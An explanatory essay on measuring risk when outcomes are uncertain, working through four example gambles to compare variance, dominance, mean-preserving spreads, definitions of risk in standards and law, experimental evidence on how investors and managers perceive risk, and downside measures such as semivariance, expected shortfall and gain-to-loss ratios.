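# Upside Variance and Risk: Judging the Good and Bad Ends of an Uncertain Outcome Separately

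## Three ways the good end of a distribution can widen

Upside variance is the spread among the good outcomes of an uncertain choice. A lottery ticket with a top prize of 100 has more of it than an otherwise identical ticket with a top prize of 20. Economists and investors have long measured risk by how far outcomes spread in either direction, and by that measure the ticket with the larger prize is riskier. In ordinary speech, though, risk means exposure to harm, which a larger prize doesn't increase. Decision theorists and financial economists have disagreed since the mid-twentieth century about whether a measure of risk should include the spread among good outcomes.

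### The basic ideas

A probability distribution lists the possible outcomes of a choice and the chance of each. A bet on a fair coin that pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails has two outcomes, 10 and 0, each with probability 0.5. The mean, or expected value, is the average outcome weighted by those chances, which here is 5. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Both outcomes are 5 away from the mean, so the variance is 25. Because squaring removes the sign, an outcome 5 above the mean adds as much variance as an equally likely outcome 5 below it.

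The tails are the far ends of a distribution, where outcomes are extreme and usually unlikely. For a homeowner without insurance, a fire is an unlikely outcome in the lower tail. A reference point is the outcome that divides gains from losses. It is often the status quo, but it can also be a fixed target or the mean. The choice can determine whether an outcome counts as a gain or a loss. A return of 3% is a gain for a saver who compares it with holding cash, but a loss for a pension fund that has promised 5%.

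Expected utility also requires a utility function, which measures how much each outcome is worth to the person choosing. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a coffee drinker who loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than one cup. If no cups has a utility of 0 and either one or two cups has a utility of 1, a coin flip between no cups and two cups has an expected utility of 0.5, while one cup for certain has an expected utility of 1, although the average number of cups is the same.

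### Four gambles

Four small gambles are enough to distinguish the cases. The status quo is 0, and the payoffs are amounts of some good, such as money or lives saved. These amounts are not yet utilities, so the value of each is still open.

| Gamble | Probability 0.1 | Probability 0.8 | Probability 0.1 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −20 | +10 | +20 | 8 | 96 |
| B | −20 | +10 | +100 | 16 | 864 |
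| C | −20 | +5 | +60 | 8 | 356 |
| D | −100 | +10 | +100 | 8 | 2,016 |

The mean of A is 0.1 × (−20) + 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 8. The three payoffs lie 28 below, 2 above and 12 above that mean, so the variance is 0.1 × 784 + 0.8 × 4 + 0.1 × 144 = 96. The same method gives the other rows.

B, C and D all have a better best outcome and a larger variance than A, but they differ from A in different ways. In B, only the top payoff changes, rising from 20 to 100, so B has an improved top. In C, the top payoff rises to 60 and the usual payoff halves, from 10 to 5. Both changes are above the status quo and the mean stays at 8, so C is a spread among gains. In D, the top payoff rises by 80 and the bottom payoff falls by 80, so D is a joint widening.

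C and D keep the same mean, so if the top improves, some other outcome must get worse. In C the middling gains get worse, and in D the worst loss does. Only B, whose mean doubles, has a better top without a worse outcome elsewhere. The description "this option has more upside variance" is true of all three, but it omits what matters most, which is whether other outcomes get worse and which ones.

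### B against A: first-order dominance

One gamble first-order dominates another if its chance of paying at least a given amount is never lower than the other's and is higher for some amount. These chances change only at amounts that one of the gambles pays, so comparing them at seven amounts is enough to check for dominance.

| Chance of at least | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
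| −20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| +5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| +10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| +20 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| +60 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| +100 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

B matches A through the fifth row and beats it in the last two, so B dominates A. C does not dominate A, because C has a 0.1 chance of reaching at least 10 and A has a 0.9 chance. A does not dominate C, because A can never reach 60. Neither A nor D dominates the other, because A is safer at −20 and D is better at 60 and above. B also dominates C and D, since no column beats it in any row.

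One gamble can dominate another even if it pays less in some events, because dominance depends only on the chances of each payoff, not on which events produce them. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) illustrates this with two tickets on one coin flip. The first pays $1 on heads, the second pays $2 on tails, and each pays nothing otherwise. The first ticket pays more if the coin lands heads, but the second dominates because it gives the same chance of at least $1 and a better chance of at least $2.

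The principle that nobody should choose a dominated option is about as secure as any in decision theory. Tarsney argues that B is at least as likely as the dominated option A to be as good as any outcome a defender of A might cite, and that A is at least as likely as B to be as bad as any outcome the defender might hold against B. He knows of no widely discussed normative theory that violates the principle. The original version of prospect theory, which describes how people actually choose, allowed violations, and a revised version replaced it largely for that reason.

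So B is better than A for anyone who prefers more of the good to less. Its variance is nine times as large.

### C and D against A: mean-preserving spreads

Dominance cannot rank A against C or D, so another comparison is needed. In *Increasing Risk*, Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970) set out to define when one distribution is more variable than another with the same mean. Their definition uses the mean-preserving spread, which moves probability outward from the middle without changing the mean. For gambles with discrete payoffs, a mean-preserving spread involves four amounts in ascending order. Some probability moves from the second amount down to the first, and some moves from the third up to the fourth. The two moves must have offsetting effects on the mean, and all other probabilities stay the same.

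For A and C the four amounts are 5, 10, 20 and 60. A probability of 0.8 moves down from 10 to 5, which lowers the mean by 0.8 × 5 = 4. A probability of 0.1 moves up from 20 to 60, which raises it by 0.1 × 40 = 4. The two changes cancel and the loss of 20 keeps its probability of 0.1, so C is a mean-preserving spread of A. For A and D the amounts are −100, −20, 20 and 100. Moving 0.1 from −20 to −100 lowers the mean by 8, and moving 0.1 from 20 to 100 raises it by 8, so D is also a mean-preserving spread of A. B is not, because its only move is upward and raises the mean by 8.

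Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that this idea is equivalent to two others. Under the first, the riskier gamble is the safer one plus noise that averages zero. C can be made from A this way. A's payment of 10 is replaced by a ticket with a 1 in 11 chance of paying 60 and otherwise 5, and its payment of 20 by a ticket with a 3 in 11 chance of paying 60 and otherwise 5. The tickets average 10 and 20, so the added noise averages zero, and the combined chances are exactly those of C. Under the second, the riskier gamble is the one that nobody with concave utility would choose over the other. Concave utility means that each further unit of gain is worth less than the one before.

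*On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk* (Abe, 2024) describes a flaw in the original proof. One step relied on the claim that every riskier distribution can be built from a chain of four-point spreads, which Deb and Seo showed in 2011 is false in general. The theorem can be restored by using a simpler spread, which moves probability from a single payoff to one lower and one higher payoff. The error doesn't affect the comparisons of A with C and A with D, because each pair differs by a single four-point spread.

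C and D differ at six amounts, too many for a single spread, but Abe also describes a form of the criterion that is easy to check. Every payoff above a chosen cap is lowered to the cap, and the mean is then taken. Of two gambles with equal means, the riskier is the one whose capped mean is lower for at least one cap and higher for none. With a cap of 10, the capped means are 7 for A, 3 for C and −1 for D. With a cap of −20, they are −20, −20 and −28. The order does not reverse at any cap, so D is riskier than C, which is riskier than A.

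The two spreads also lower the capped mean at different caps. C has the same capped mean as A for every cap up to 5 and falls behind only when gains between 5 and 60 start to count. D falls behind A as soon as losses beyond −20 count. The criterion has no reference point, so by Rothschild and Stiglitz's definition the move from A to C increases risk in the same sense as the move from A to D, even though no loss is larger or more likely in C than in A.

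Variance gives the same order for these three gambles (96, 356 and 2,016), but the agreement is not guaranteed. Rothschild and Stiglitz stress that variance ranks every pair of distributions with equal means, while their own criterion leaves many pairs unranked. A gamble that pays −40, +13 and +16 with the usual probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 has a mean of 8 and a variance of about 257, well below the 356 of C. Someone who cares only about losses beyond 20 would still choose C, and someone with no use for anything above 13 would choose the new gamble. Both are averse to risk in the standard sense, so the lower variance does not determine which gamble a risk-averse person would choose.

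### What counts as risk, and what depends on it

Which of the three changes, if any, adds risk? And does the answer alter the choice, or only the label?

A person should take B over A whether they call it risky or safe, so for an individual the label seems not to matter. It does matter when an institution turns a risk score into a rule, as institutions often do. A fund that refuses any option with a variance above 500 would reject B, at 864, and accept C, at 356, even though B dominates C. C and A have equal means, so the choice between them depends entirely on whether spread among gains counts against an option. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people can dislike such a spread for different reasons. Someone may have little use for further gains, or may value every unit equally and still dislike gambling. D has a better best case but a far worse worst case, and a rule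 that misjudges it can do real damage.

There are three ways to treat upside variance: penalise it, ignore it or credit it against downside risk. The results differ between these treatments for every one of the changes.

The older practice is to penalise a wider good end. Herdegen, Khan and Munari (2024), in *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses*, trace this practice to the founding work on expected utility and portfolio choice, where risk meant dispersion around the expected value and variance became the standard measure. Measured by variance, B, C and D are all riskier than A, and B is riskier than C.

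A measure that counts only outcomes below the reference point ignores widening at the good end. The average loss below 0, with gains counted as zero, is 2 for A, B and C and 10 for D, so by this measure only the joint widening adds risk. Harry Markowitz, who is known for using variance in portfolio choice, also proposed a one-sided alternative, the semivariance, which averages only squared shortfalls.

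Crediting lets gains offset losses. In its simplest form, the score is the average loss minus the average gain, which is the mean with its sign reversed. A, C and D each score −8 and B scores −16, so B becomes the safest of the four. D is rated as safe as A because an extra 80 at the top cancels an extra 80 at the bottom.

That last result is the hardest to accept. Herdegen and colleagues give two reasons for caution about letting gains make up for large losses. Gains and losses happen in different futures, so the 100 that D might have paid doesn't help someone who has lost 100. Gains and losses may also fall to different people. If a regulator uses a score of this kind to set how much capital a bank must hold, a bank with a worse pattern of default can pass because its surplus in good years is larger, but the depositors the rule protects have no direct share in that surplus.

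## Settling what the word "risk" covers

An assessor's definition of risk partly determines whether they penalise, ignore or credit upside variance, even before they choose a formula. If the definition covers only harm, gamble B cannot be riskier than gamble A, because their losses are the same. If it covers any departure from what was expected, B can be riskier. Standards bodies and legislators have adopted different definitions.

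### Definitions in standards and law

The best-known two-sided definition of risk is in ISO 31000, the risk management guidelines of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which define it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". *Risk*, part of the European Union Agency for Railways' material on safety management, gives an ISO definition with the same wording and notes that an effect is a deviation from the expected, "positive or negative". ISO (2018) summarizes its guidelines by describing risks as things that can pose threats or offer opportunities. The 2018 edition is still current, but ISO is revising it and had a committee draft at the end of its comment stage in March 2026.

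The Project Management Institute, the main professional body for project managers, also defines a risk as any uncertain event that would affect a project's objectives, for better or worse. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adapted ISO's approach for its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, which can be positive, negative or both, although most of the framework's guidance is about harm.

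Article 3(2) of the European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, which leaves out benefits. The Society for Risk Analysis, an association of researchers, lists several acceptable definitions in its glossary. One is the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence, which covers only harm. Another is the consequences of an activity together with the uncertainty about them, which can also include benefits. The glossary covers the measurement of risk separately from its definition.

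Under the AI Act's definition, only the move from gamble A to gamble D increases risk. ISO's definition is harder to apply. The moves from A to B, C and D all change how far outcomes can deviate from the expected, but the definition leaves open whether a larger positive deviation raises or lowers the total risk. A two-sided definition is therefore compatible with either penalising or crediting upside variance.

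If "the expected" means the average, "deviation from the expected" also has the odd effect of making the same payoff positive in one case and negative in another. A's usual payoff of 10 is a positive deviation because A's average is 8, but a payoff of 10 from B is a negative deviation because B's average is 16, though the person who receives it is no worse off.

### Should one word cover both?

David Hillson, a consultant on project risk, made the practical case for the two-sided definition in 2002. Project teams already search for threats, rank them, assign someone to each and plan a response. Hillson argued that opportunities need the same routine and rarely get it. He matched each standard response to a threat with a response to an opportunity, pairing avoiding with exploiting and reducing with enhancing. On this view, a team that records only threats might never look for the change that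 turns A into B.

Stephen Ward and Chris Chapman, who also work on project management, agreed in 2003 that teams neglect opportunities, but they blamed the word "risk", which they argued makes people think of threats even when the official definition is neutral. They proposed managing "uncertainty" instead. Terje Aven, a risk researcher who led the work on the Society for Risk Analysis glossary, has criticised ISO's wording because it can be read in too many ways. He prefers to define risk as consequences plus uncertainty. That definition includes good consequences, but the assessor describes them without having to reduce them to a single figure.

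ISO has begun to separate "risk" from "opportunity" in its quality management standard, ISO 9001. *ISO 9001:2026 and the Rise of Opportunity Based Thinking*, an article by the training firm Quality Gurus, points out that the vocabulary accompanying the previous edition counted positive effects as risk. An annex in the draft of the new edition stated that risks are not opportunities. The American National Standards Institute's *ISO 9001:2026* lists the separation of the two among the main changes, and the certification body NSF gave the publication date as 16 September 2026. According to Quality Magazine, critics had argued for years that the normal name for a "positive risk" is an opportunity. The revisers decided to use both words to make the document less confusing, without changing what they expect organisations to do.

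The British standards body BSI gives the example of a company that introduces an AI-driven process. The company considers possible failures and cyber threats, as well as whether the process could cut costs or open new markets. It can do both whether or not it calls the new markets a "risk". Hillson wants someone to look for the good outcomes, and that doesn't require using the same word for good and bad ones.

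The main objection to using "risk" for both good and bad outcomes is that it makes adding them into a single total seem natural, and that total can hide harm, as when netting gave D the same score as A. The danger comes from the netting, which a two-sided definition doesn't require. People who use a harm-only definition can still weigh benefits elsewhere in the assessment.

So the better choice depends on what the organisation will use the result for. A project team listing things to watch loses little by including opportunities. An institution that limits "risk" has more reason to confine the word to harm, since a total that combines good and bad outcomes could exclude B or admit D.

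### How investors apply the word

Ward and Chapman's argument depends on the claim that people hear "risk" as threat, whatever the official definition. Finance is a good place to test this claim because its textbooks and regulators have long equated risk with variance. Holzmeister, Huber and colleagues (2020), in *What Drives Risk Perception?*, surveyed 2,213 finance professionals and 4,559 people outside finance in nine countries.

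Each participant saw nine histograms of possible yearly returns on an investment, one at a time and in random order. For each they rated how risky the investment seemed, from 1 ("not risky at all") to 7 ("very risky"), and how likely they would be to invest, also from 1 to 7. Every histogram had an average return of 6%. The researchers varied three other properties:

- The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, was either 16% or 32%.
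- The skewness was negative, zero or positive. A distribution with positive skewness has its longer tail on the side of high returns.
- The kurtosis was ordinary or high. High kurtosis means that more of the spread comes from rare, extreme returns, while most returns lie close to the middle.

The table shows the estimated effect of each change, in points on the seven-point scales, relative to a symmetric distribution with a standard deviation of 16% and ordinary kurtosis.

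| Change | Perceived risk, professionals | Perceived risk, laypeople | Willingness to invest, professionals | Willingness to invest, laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation doubled | +0.04 | −0.02 | −0.35 | −0.26 |
| Positive skewness | +0.42 | +0.35 | −0.40 | −0.34 |
| Negative skewness | −0.26 | −0.23 | +0.42 | +0.36 |
| High kurtosis | −0.04 | −0.05 | +0.20 | +0.17 |

Doubling the standard deviation, which quadruples the variance, had no statistically significant effect on perceived risk in either group. Skewness did have a significant effect. Participants rated an investment as riskier when its long tail was on the side of high returns, which seems at first to favour penalising upside variance.

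This is because the average is fixed at 6%, so if a few returns are very high, many others must be lower, and more of them fall below zero. The probability of a loss alone accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the professionals' average ratings of the nine investments, and 78.7% for laypeople. Once the researchers controlled for that probability, skewness had no significant further effect. Skewness also stopped mattering in the high-kurtosis distributions, which the researchers attribute to those distributions' lower chance of loss. Participants seem to have been reacting to the extra losses that came with the long upper tail, not to the tail itself.

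Those percentages are less impressive than they look because they describe only nine averages. The properties of the distributions explained under 5% of the variation in individual ratings of risk. Loss probability also doesn't fit every comparison. For a bell-shaped distribution with an average of 6%, raising the standard deviation from 16% to 32% raises the chance of a loss from about 35% to about 43%, but the professionals' ratings changed by only 0.04 points.

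Variance did make people less willing to invest, even though it didn't make them call the investment riskier. Holzmeister and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with two assets. One loses $5 with probability 0.25 and otherwise gains $10, and the other loses $8 with probability 0.25 and otherwise gains $11. Both average $6.25. An investor who judges risk by the chance of loss will call them equally risky, but will probably prefer the narrower one if their utility is concave. People can thus dislike a spread of outcomes without calling it risk. (One sentence in the paper has willingness to invest rising with positive skewness, but the regression results in the table show the opposite.)

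The experiment's design has limits that matter for upside variance. The choices were hypothetical, and the researchers did not pay participants for performance because earlier studies had found that payment had little effect. Skewness and kurtosis are hard to read off a histogram, and the researchers acknowledge they cannot tell whether participants connected the differences they saw with these properties. Most importantly, the average was always 6%, so no participant saw an investment whose best outcomes improved while nothing else got worse, as happens in the move from A to B.

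### How managers apply it

A Danish experiment does include such a change. In *What Is Risk to Managers?*, Christoffersen, Holzmeister and Plenborg (2023) showed each of 4,287 managers of small and medium-sized companies one hypothetical investment project with a worst, a base and a best case. Each case came with a likelihood, a profit or loss and a yearly rate of return, and the two profitable cases also came with a time to break even. In one example, a project costing 13 million kroner had a 10% chance of losing 3.9 million, a 70% chance of gaining 4.3 million and a 20% chance of gaining 21 million.

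The researchers drew the figures at random within set ranges and scaled them to the manager's own company. Managers rated each project twice on seven-point scales, once for riskiness and once for attractiveness. The researchers reversed the attractiveness ratings to measure unattractiveness, so that the results would be easier to compare. Each effect below is the change in the rating, in standard deviations, when one feature of the project increases by one standard deviation. An increase in the worst-case return means a smaller loss.

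| Feature of the project | Perceived risk | Perceived unattractiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the investment (logarithm) | +0.168 | +0.017 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of the worst case | +0.138 | +0.112 |
| Return in the worst case | −0.082 | −0.063 |
| Return in the base case | −0.019 (not significant) | −0.046 |
| Return in the best case | −0.029 (not significant) | −0.032 |
| Likelihood of the best case | +0.020 (not significant) | −0.039 (not significant) |

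The worst case clearly affected the ratings of risk. Christoffersen and colleagues conclude that a project's downsides determine how risky managers think it is, while its upsides also help to make it attractive. The evidence for that contrast is weak, at least for the size of the best outcome. A higher best-case return lowered perceived risk by 0.029 and unattractiveness by 0.032, and the difference between these effects is far from significant. One effect just reaches the usual threshold for significance and the other just misses it. The results for the likelihood of the best case support the contrast slightly better. That likelihood had no significant effect on either rating alone, but its effects on the two ratings differed significantly at the 5% level.

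Raising the best-case return while the other cases stay the same improves only the top end, like the move from A to B. If managers used "risk" to mean variance, this change should have raised their ratings of risk. The estimated effect is instead negative, with a 95% interval from about −0.06 to zero. Lowering the base-case return while raising the best-case return would resemble the move from A to C. Neither return had a significant effect on perceived risk, so that combination should barely change it either.

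The size of the investment had the largest effect. When the percentage returns stay the same, a larger investment increases both the possible gain and the possible loss in kroner, so it is close to a joint widening, like the move from A to D. Managers rated larger investments as riskier but no less attractive. They also seemed to consider the likelihood and the size of the worst case separately. Someone who multiplied the two to get an expected loss would react more strongly to a bigger loss when it was more likely, and the researchers found no sign of that.

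The project was again hypothetical, and the managers had no money at stake. Only 21.7% of the 19,759 managers invited gave usable answers, and their companies were somewhat larger on average than those of the other invited managers. All the effects are small. The project's features and the controls for company size together explained about 4% of the variation in perceived risk. The study also shares an author with the survey of investors, so it isn't fully independent confirmation.

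Interviews from the 1980s had suggested the same pattern. *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (March and Shapira, 1987) compared executives' ideas of risk with those of decision theory. It drew on Shapira's interviews with 50 American and Israeli executives, and on work by MacCrimmon and colleagues, who interviewed 129 executives in Canada and the United States and surveyed 509. Christoffersen and colleagues summarise these studies as showing that executives did not regard good outcomes as an important part of risk. When Shapira asked managers to evaluate uncertain prospects, 80% wanted to know the worst outcome or the maximum loss. Most thought risk should be expressed in numbers but said they wouldn't work that way themselves, and they doubted that a single number could capture it.

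The interviews and the later experiments gave different results on probability. March and Shapira concluded that managers are "quite insensitive" to estimates of how likely outcomes are, but the likelihood of loss was one of the strongest influences in both experiments. The format may explain some of this difference, because the Danish managers were given the likelihood of each case and the investors could read it from a chart, while executives at work seldom have such figures. In *Risk Taking*, a later book based on a survey of 700 managers, Shapira reports that managers create scenarios and do not estimate probabilities.

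### When a loss could be ruinous

The Danish managers responded to the size of the worst case, and an older experiment suggests that size matters most when a loss threatens survival. Judging risk only by the chance of a loss ignores size. All four gambles have a 0.1 chance of ending below zero, so they would count as equally risky, although D can lose five times as much as A.

Laughhunn, Payne and Crum (1980), in *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns*, tested 237 managers from companies in the United States, Canada and Europe, and obtained usable results from 224. A computer offered each manager a series of choices between options with the same average outcome. In a typical opening choice, the manager could accept a certain loss of $10 or take an even chance of losing nothing or $20. Further choices varied the probabilities until the researchers could estimate how much more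 heavily the manager weighed a large shortfall than a small one. Some managers imagined the money was their own and others that it belonged to their company, and in one group the losses ran to millions of dollars.

When no loss threatened the company, 158 of the 224 managers (71%) were risk-seeking below the target of zero. They would rather gamble on avoiding a loss altogether than accept a smaller one for certain.

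One group of 75 managers then faced a possible loss of $20 million, which the researchers told them could bankrupt the company. The number who were risk-averse rose from 34 to 48. The paper's abstract says that 64% of the managers switched to risk aversion, but 64% is the share who were risk-averse when bankruptcy was possible, and many of them were already risk-averse before. Based on the paper's other figures, 21 managers switched to risk aversion and 7 switched away from it, which is still a significant shift but a much smaller one than the abstract suggests.

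Laughhunn and colleagues caution that their sample was not random and that people may behave differently when the choices are real. The ruinous choices also involved sums at least five times larger than those in the group's other choices, so some of the change may be due to the size of the sums rather than the prospect of bankruptcy.

### From how people speak to how they should choose

Studies like these can show what people are likely to understand by "risk". If a fund reports a high "risk" score because its returns vary widely, many investors will take it to mean that they are likely to lose money. Professional training doesn't appear to prevent this, since finance professionals and laypeople gave nearly the same answers. European rules required funds to summarise risk on a seven-step scale based on the variability of past returns. Holzmeister and colleagues proposed replacing the scale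 with a kind of nutrition label showing variance, skewness and the probability of loss separately. An assessor who calls B riskier than A should expect the same misunderstanding.

Common usage is a poor guide to how one ought to choose. Most of the managers in the 1980 experiment preferred to gamble when every option involved an expected loss, but that doesn't mean a wider spread of losses is good or that a company should seek one. The chance of a loss was the best single predictor of what investors called risky, but under a rule based only on that chance, a company could exchange a possible loss of 20 for an equally likely loss of 100 without raising its risk score.

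In expected utility theory, a rational choice depends on the person's own values, and experiments are one way to learn what those are. Laughhunn and colleagues similarly argued that formal models should match the decision-maker's attitude to risk as closely as possible, because managers will otherwise ignore them. They meant models that assume people are averse to risk across all outcomes, which most of the managers they studied were not.

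The argument is reasonable for someone who invests their own money and would keep the same preferences after reflection. It is weaker when a preference changes with how the outcomes are described, and weaker still when the losses fall on other people.

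## Dividing the distribution and measuring each side

An assessor who limits "risk" to harm still has to decide where harm begins. The procedure is to choose a reference point, separate the outcomes below it from those above it, measure each side, and report both results along with the reference point.

Relative to the status quo of 0, gamble A has an average loss of 2 and an average gain of 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 10. D has an average loss of 10 and an average gain of 18. Both have a net average gain of 8, so reporting losses and gains separately preserves a difference that is lost in the net figure.

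### Partial moments

These averages are partial moments. A partial moment averages the deviations on one side of the reference point and counts every outcome on the other side as zero. For a reference point t and an outcome x:

- The lower partial moment of order n is the average of (t − x)ⁿ for outcomes below t, counting all others as zero.
- The upper partial moment of order n is the average of (x − t)ⁿ for outcomes above t, counting all others as zero.

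The order n sets how much more a large deviation matters than a small one. At order 1, a certain loss of 2 and a 0.1 chance of losing 20 both score 2. At order 2, the gamble scores higher, at 40 against 4. At order 0.5, the certain loss scores higher, at about 1.41 against 0.45. A textbook section, *Alternative risk measures*, matches orders above 1 with risk-averse investors, order 1 with neutral ones and orders between 0 and 1 with risk-seeking ones. By that scheme, the 71% of managers whom Laughhunn and colleagues found to be risk-seeking below the target have an order below 1.

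The semivariance is the lower partial moment of order 2. Its square root, the downside deviation, is in the same units as the payoffs. *The Sortino Ratio* (Kidd 2012) uses "semideviation" for shortfalls below the mean and "downside deviation" for shortfalls below a target the investor sets, but other writers use "semideviation" for both.

With a reference point of 0, the four gambles have these partial moments:

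| Measured from 0 | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss (lower, order 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Average gain (upper, order 1) | 10 | 18 | 10 | 18 |
| Semivariance (lower, order 2) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Upper second moment (upper, order 2) | 120 | 1,080 | 380 | 1,080 |

A and C differ only in the row for the upper second moment, so an assessor who leaves it out cannot report the spread among gains.

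The two second moments have a simple relation to the variance. An outcome's distance from t equals its distance from the mean plus the distance from the mean to t. Squaring that sum and averaging it gives the variance, the squared distance from the mean to t, and a cross term that vanishes because distances from the mean average zero. Therefore:

semivariance + upper second moment = variance + (mean − t)²

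For A this is 40 + 120 = 96 + 8², and for B it is 40 + 1,080 = 864 + 16². The formula also shows whether a rise in variance comes from gains or losses, which the variance alone does not. C's variance is 260 higher than A's, all of it from gains. D's variance is 1,920 higher than A's, with 960 from gains and 960 from losses.

### Roy, Markowitz and Fishburn

The idea of measuring only the bad side is as old as modern portfolio theory. In 1952, the year Markowitz published his first paper on portfolio choice, the economist A. D. Roy proposed a rule called safety first. Chiu, Wong and Li (2012), in *Roy's Safety-First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events*, describe it as minimising the probability that final wealth falls below a disaster level the investor has chosen beforehand, while keeping expected final wealth at or above that level.

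The probability of falling below a target is a partial moment of order 0, since every shortfall counts as 1 whatever its size. The four gambles are equally likely to end in disaster if the disaster level is 0, but only D can end in disaster if the level is −50.

Roy's rule doesn't always favour a longer upper tail. In *Safety Third*, Pav (2015) found that whether an investor who follows the rule wants positive skew depends on the length of the investment, the expected return and the disaster level. For example, the rule ranks A and C equally when the disaster level is 0, but ranks A higher when it is 8, because A's usual payoff of 10 is above that level and C's usual payoff of 5 is below it.

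Markowitz considered the semivariance in his 1959 book but built his theory on the variance, for reasons of "cost, convenience, and familiarity". According to Kidd, the semivariance was too complex to calculate at the time without computers. Markowitz returned to the subject in his Nobel lecture, published as *Foundations of Portfolio Theory* (Markowitz 1991). *Mean-Semivariance Behavior* (Estrada 2003) quotes him as saying that semivariance "seems more plausible than variance as a measure of risk" because it measures only adverse deviations.

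Peter Fishburn generalised the approach in 1977 by letting the decision-maker choose both the target t and the order n. He also showed that such a person's utility for an outcome x is x above the target and x − k(t − x)ⁿ below it, where k sets the weight on shortfalls. Averaging this utility over all outcomes gives the mean minus k times the lower partial moment. With t = 0, n = 2 and k = 0.1, A and C each score 8 − 4 = 4, B scores 16 − 4 = 12 and D scores 8 − 100 = −92.

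That utility function is a straight line above the target, so each further unit of gain is worth as much as the last. Anyone who ranks gambles by their mean and their losses below a target makes the same assumption, which is why A and C rank equally.

Fishburn and Kochenberger (1978), in *Two-Piece von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions*, checked this shape against 30 utility functions that earlier researchers had drawn up for individual managers, farmers, oil drillers and others. They fitted separate curves below and above each person's target. Most of the curves above the target were concave, which means that most of these people would have preferred A to C. Most of the curves below it were convex, which means that most people were risk-seeking there. Utility was usually steeper below the target than above it, and the median ratio of the two slopes was about 4.8.

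The sample was not random, and Fishburn and Kochenberger identified each target by looking at the plotted data. The target was usually zero gain, but in four of the ten functions from oil drillers it was a loss. Drillers who expect to pay for some dry wells may not regard a small loss as a bad result. An assessor who assumes that everyone's target is zero would misread these drillers.

### Expected shortfall

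Expected shortfall is the average loss in a stated worst fraction of cases. For the worst 10%, it is 20 for A, B and C and 100 for D. Banks and investors often use it alongside value at risk, the loss at the edge of that worst fraction. Unlike expected shortfall, value at risk doesn't reflect how bad the cases beyond that edge are.

Expected shortfall requires the assessor to choose a fraction, and this choice matters in much the same way as the choice of a target. At 10%, A and C have the same expected shortfall of 20. The worst 20% of cases for A include the loss of 20 and an equal probability of gaining 10, so the expected shortfall is (20 − 10) / 2 = 5. C is worse at 20% because its middling gain is only 5, which makes its expected shortfall (20 − 5) / 2 = 7.5.

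The average can also hide a rare disaster. *Comparing downside risk measures for heavy tailed distributions* warns that expected shortfall may not always distinguish between assets with different risks. Suppose a gamble has a 1% chance of losing 110 and a 9% chance of losing 10. Its expected shortfall at 10% is (0.01 × 110 + 0.09 × 10) / 0.1 = 20, the same as A's, although it can lose more than five times as much. Its semivariance about 0 is 130, compared with 40 for A, because squaring gives the loss of 110 much more weight.

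### Ratios of gain to loss

Investors often want one figure for ranking funds, so they divide a measure of reward by a measure of downside. Three of these ratios use partial moments.

| Ratio | Numerator | Denominator | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortino | Mean minus target | Downside deviation | 1.26 | 2.53 | 1.26 | 0.25 |
| Upside potential | Average gain above target | Downside deviation | 1.58 | 2.85 | 1.58 | 0.57 |
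| Omega | Average gain above target | Average loss below target | 5 | 9 | 5 | 1.8 |

The Sortino ratio adapts the better-known Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above that of a risk-free investment by the standard deviation, so unusually good years count against a fund. It is named after Frank Sortino of the Pension Research Institute, who also devised the upside potential ratio. Keating and Shadwick (2002) introduced Omega in *A Universal Performance Measure*. They meant it as a function to calculate at every possible target, because the whole curve preserves all the information in the distribution. Many users calculate it at just one target, which discards most of that information.

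With a target of 0, all three ratios rank B first and D last, and tie A with C. The ratios can't replace the two separate numbers, because they measure the balance between the two sides but not their size. This matters to anyone setting a limit on harm, because if every payoff in A were ten times as large, the possible loss would be 200 but all three ratios would stay the same.

### Choosing the reference point

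The same gambles can look quite different from another reference point. The table gives their semivariances from four reference points, and the last row assumes that doing nothing would lead to a loss of 30.

| Reference point | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo (0) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Fixed target (10) | 90 | 90 | 110 | 1,210 |
| Each gamble's own mean | 78.4 | 158.4 | 85.6 | 1,166.4 |
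| Result of not acting (−30) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 490 |

B's semivariance about its mean is roughly twice A's, although no outcome in B is worse than the matching outcome in A. B's higher top payoff doubles the mean, so the loss of 20 is 36 below the mean instead of 28 and contributes 129.6 to the semivariance instead of 78.4. The usual payoff of 10 now also falls below the mean, which adds 28.8. A one-sided measure can therefore still increase when the top payoff improves, if its reference point rises with that payoff.

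This is an easy mistake to make, because semivariance about the mean is a standard textbook definition. It does no damage when the options have equal means. A, C and D all average 8, so for those three the mean works as a fixed target of 8. When means differ, the assessor should use one reference point for every option. (A later section tests these measures for agreement with dominance.)

*Mean-Risk Analysis with Enhanced Behavioral Content* (Cillo and Delquié, 2013) compares a gamble's outcomes with one another instead of with a single target. This suits the paper's subject, disappointment, since someone who receives 10 from B may well regret missing 100. But the differences between outcomes also grow when the best outcome improves, so they are a poor measure of harm.

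A fixed target avoids this problem because it doesn't move when the best outcomes improve. Investors call it the minimum accepted return. Kidd lists an absolute return, the return on an index, the risk-free rate and zero as possible targets, and points out that funds' Sortino ratios can be compared only if they all use the same one.

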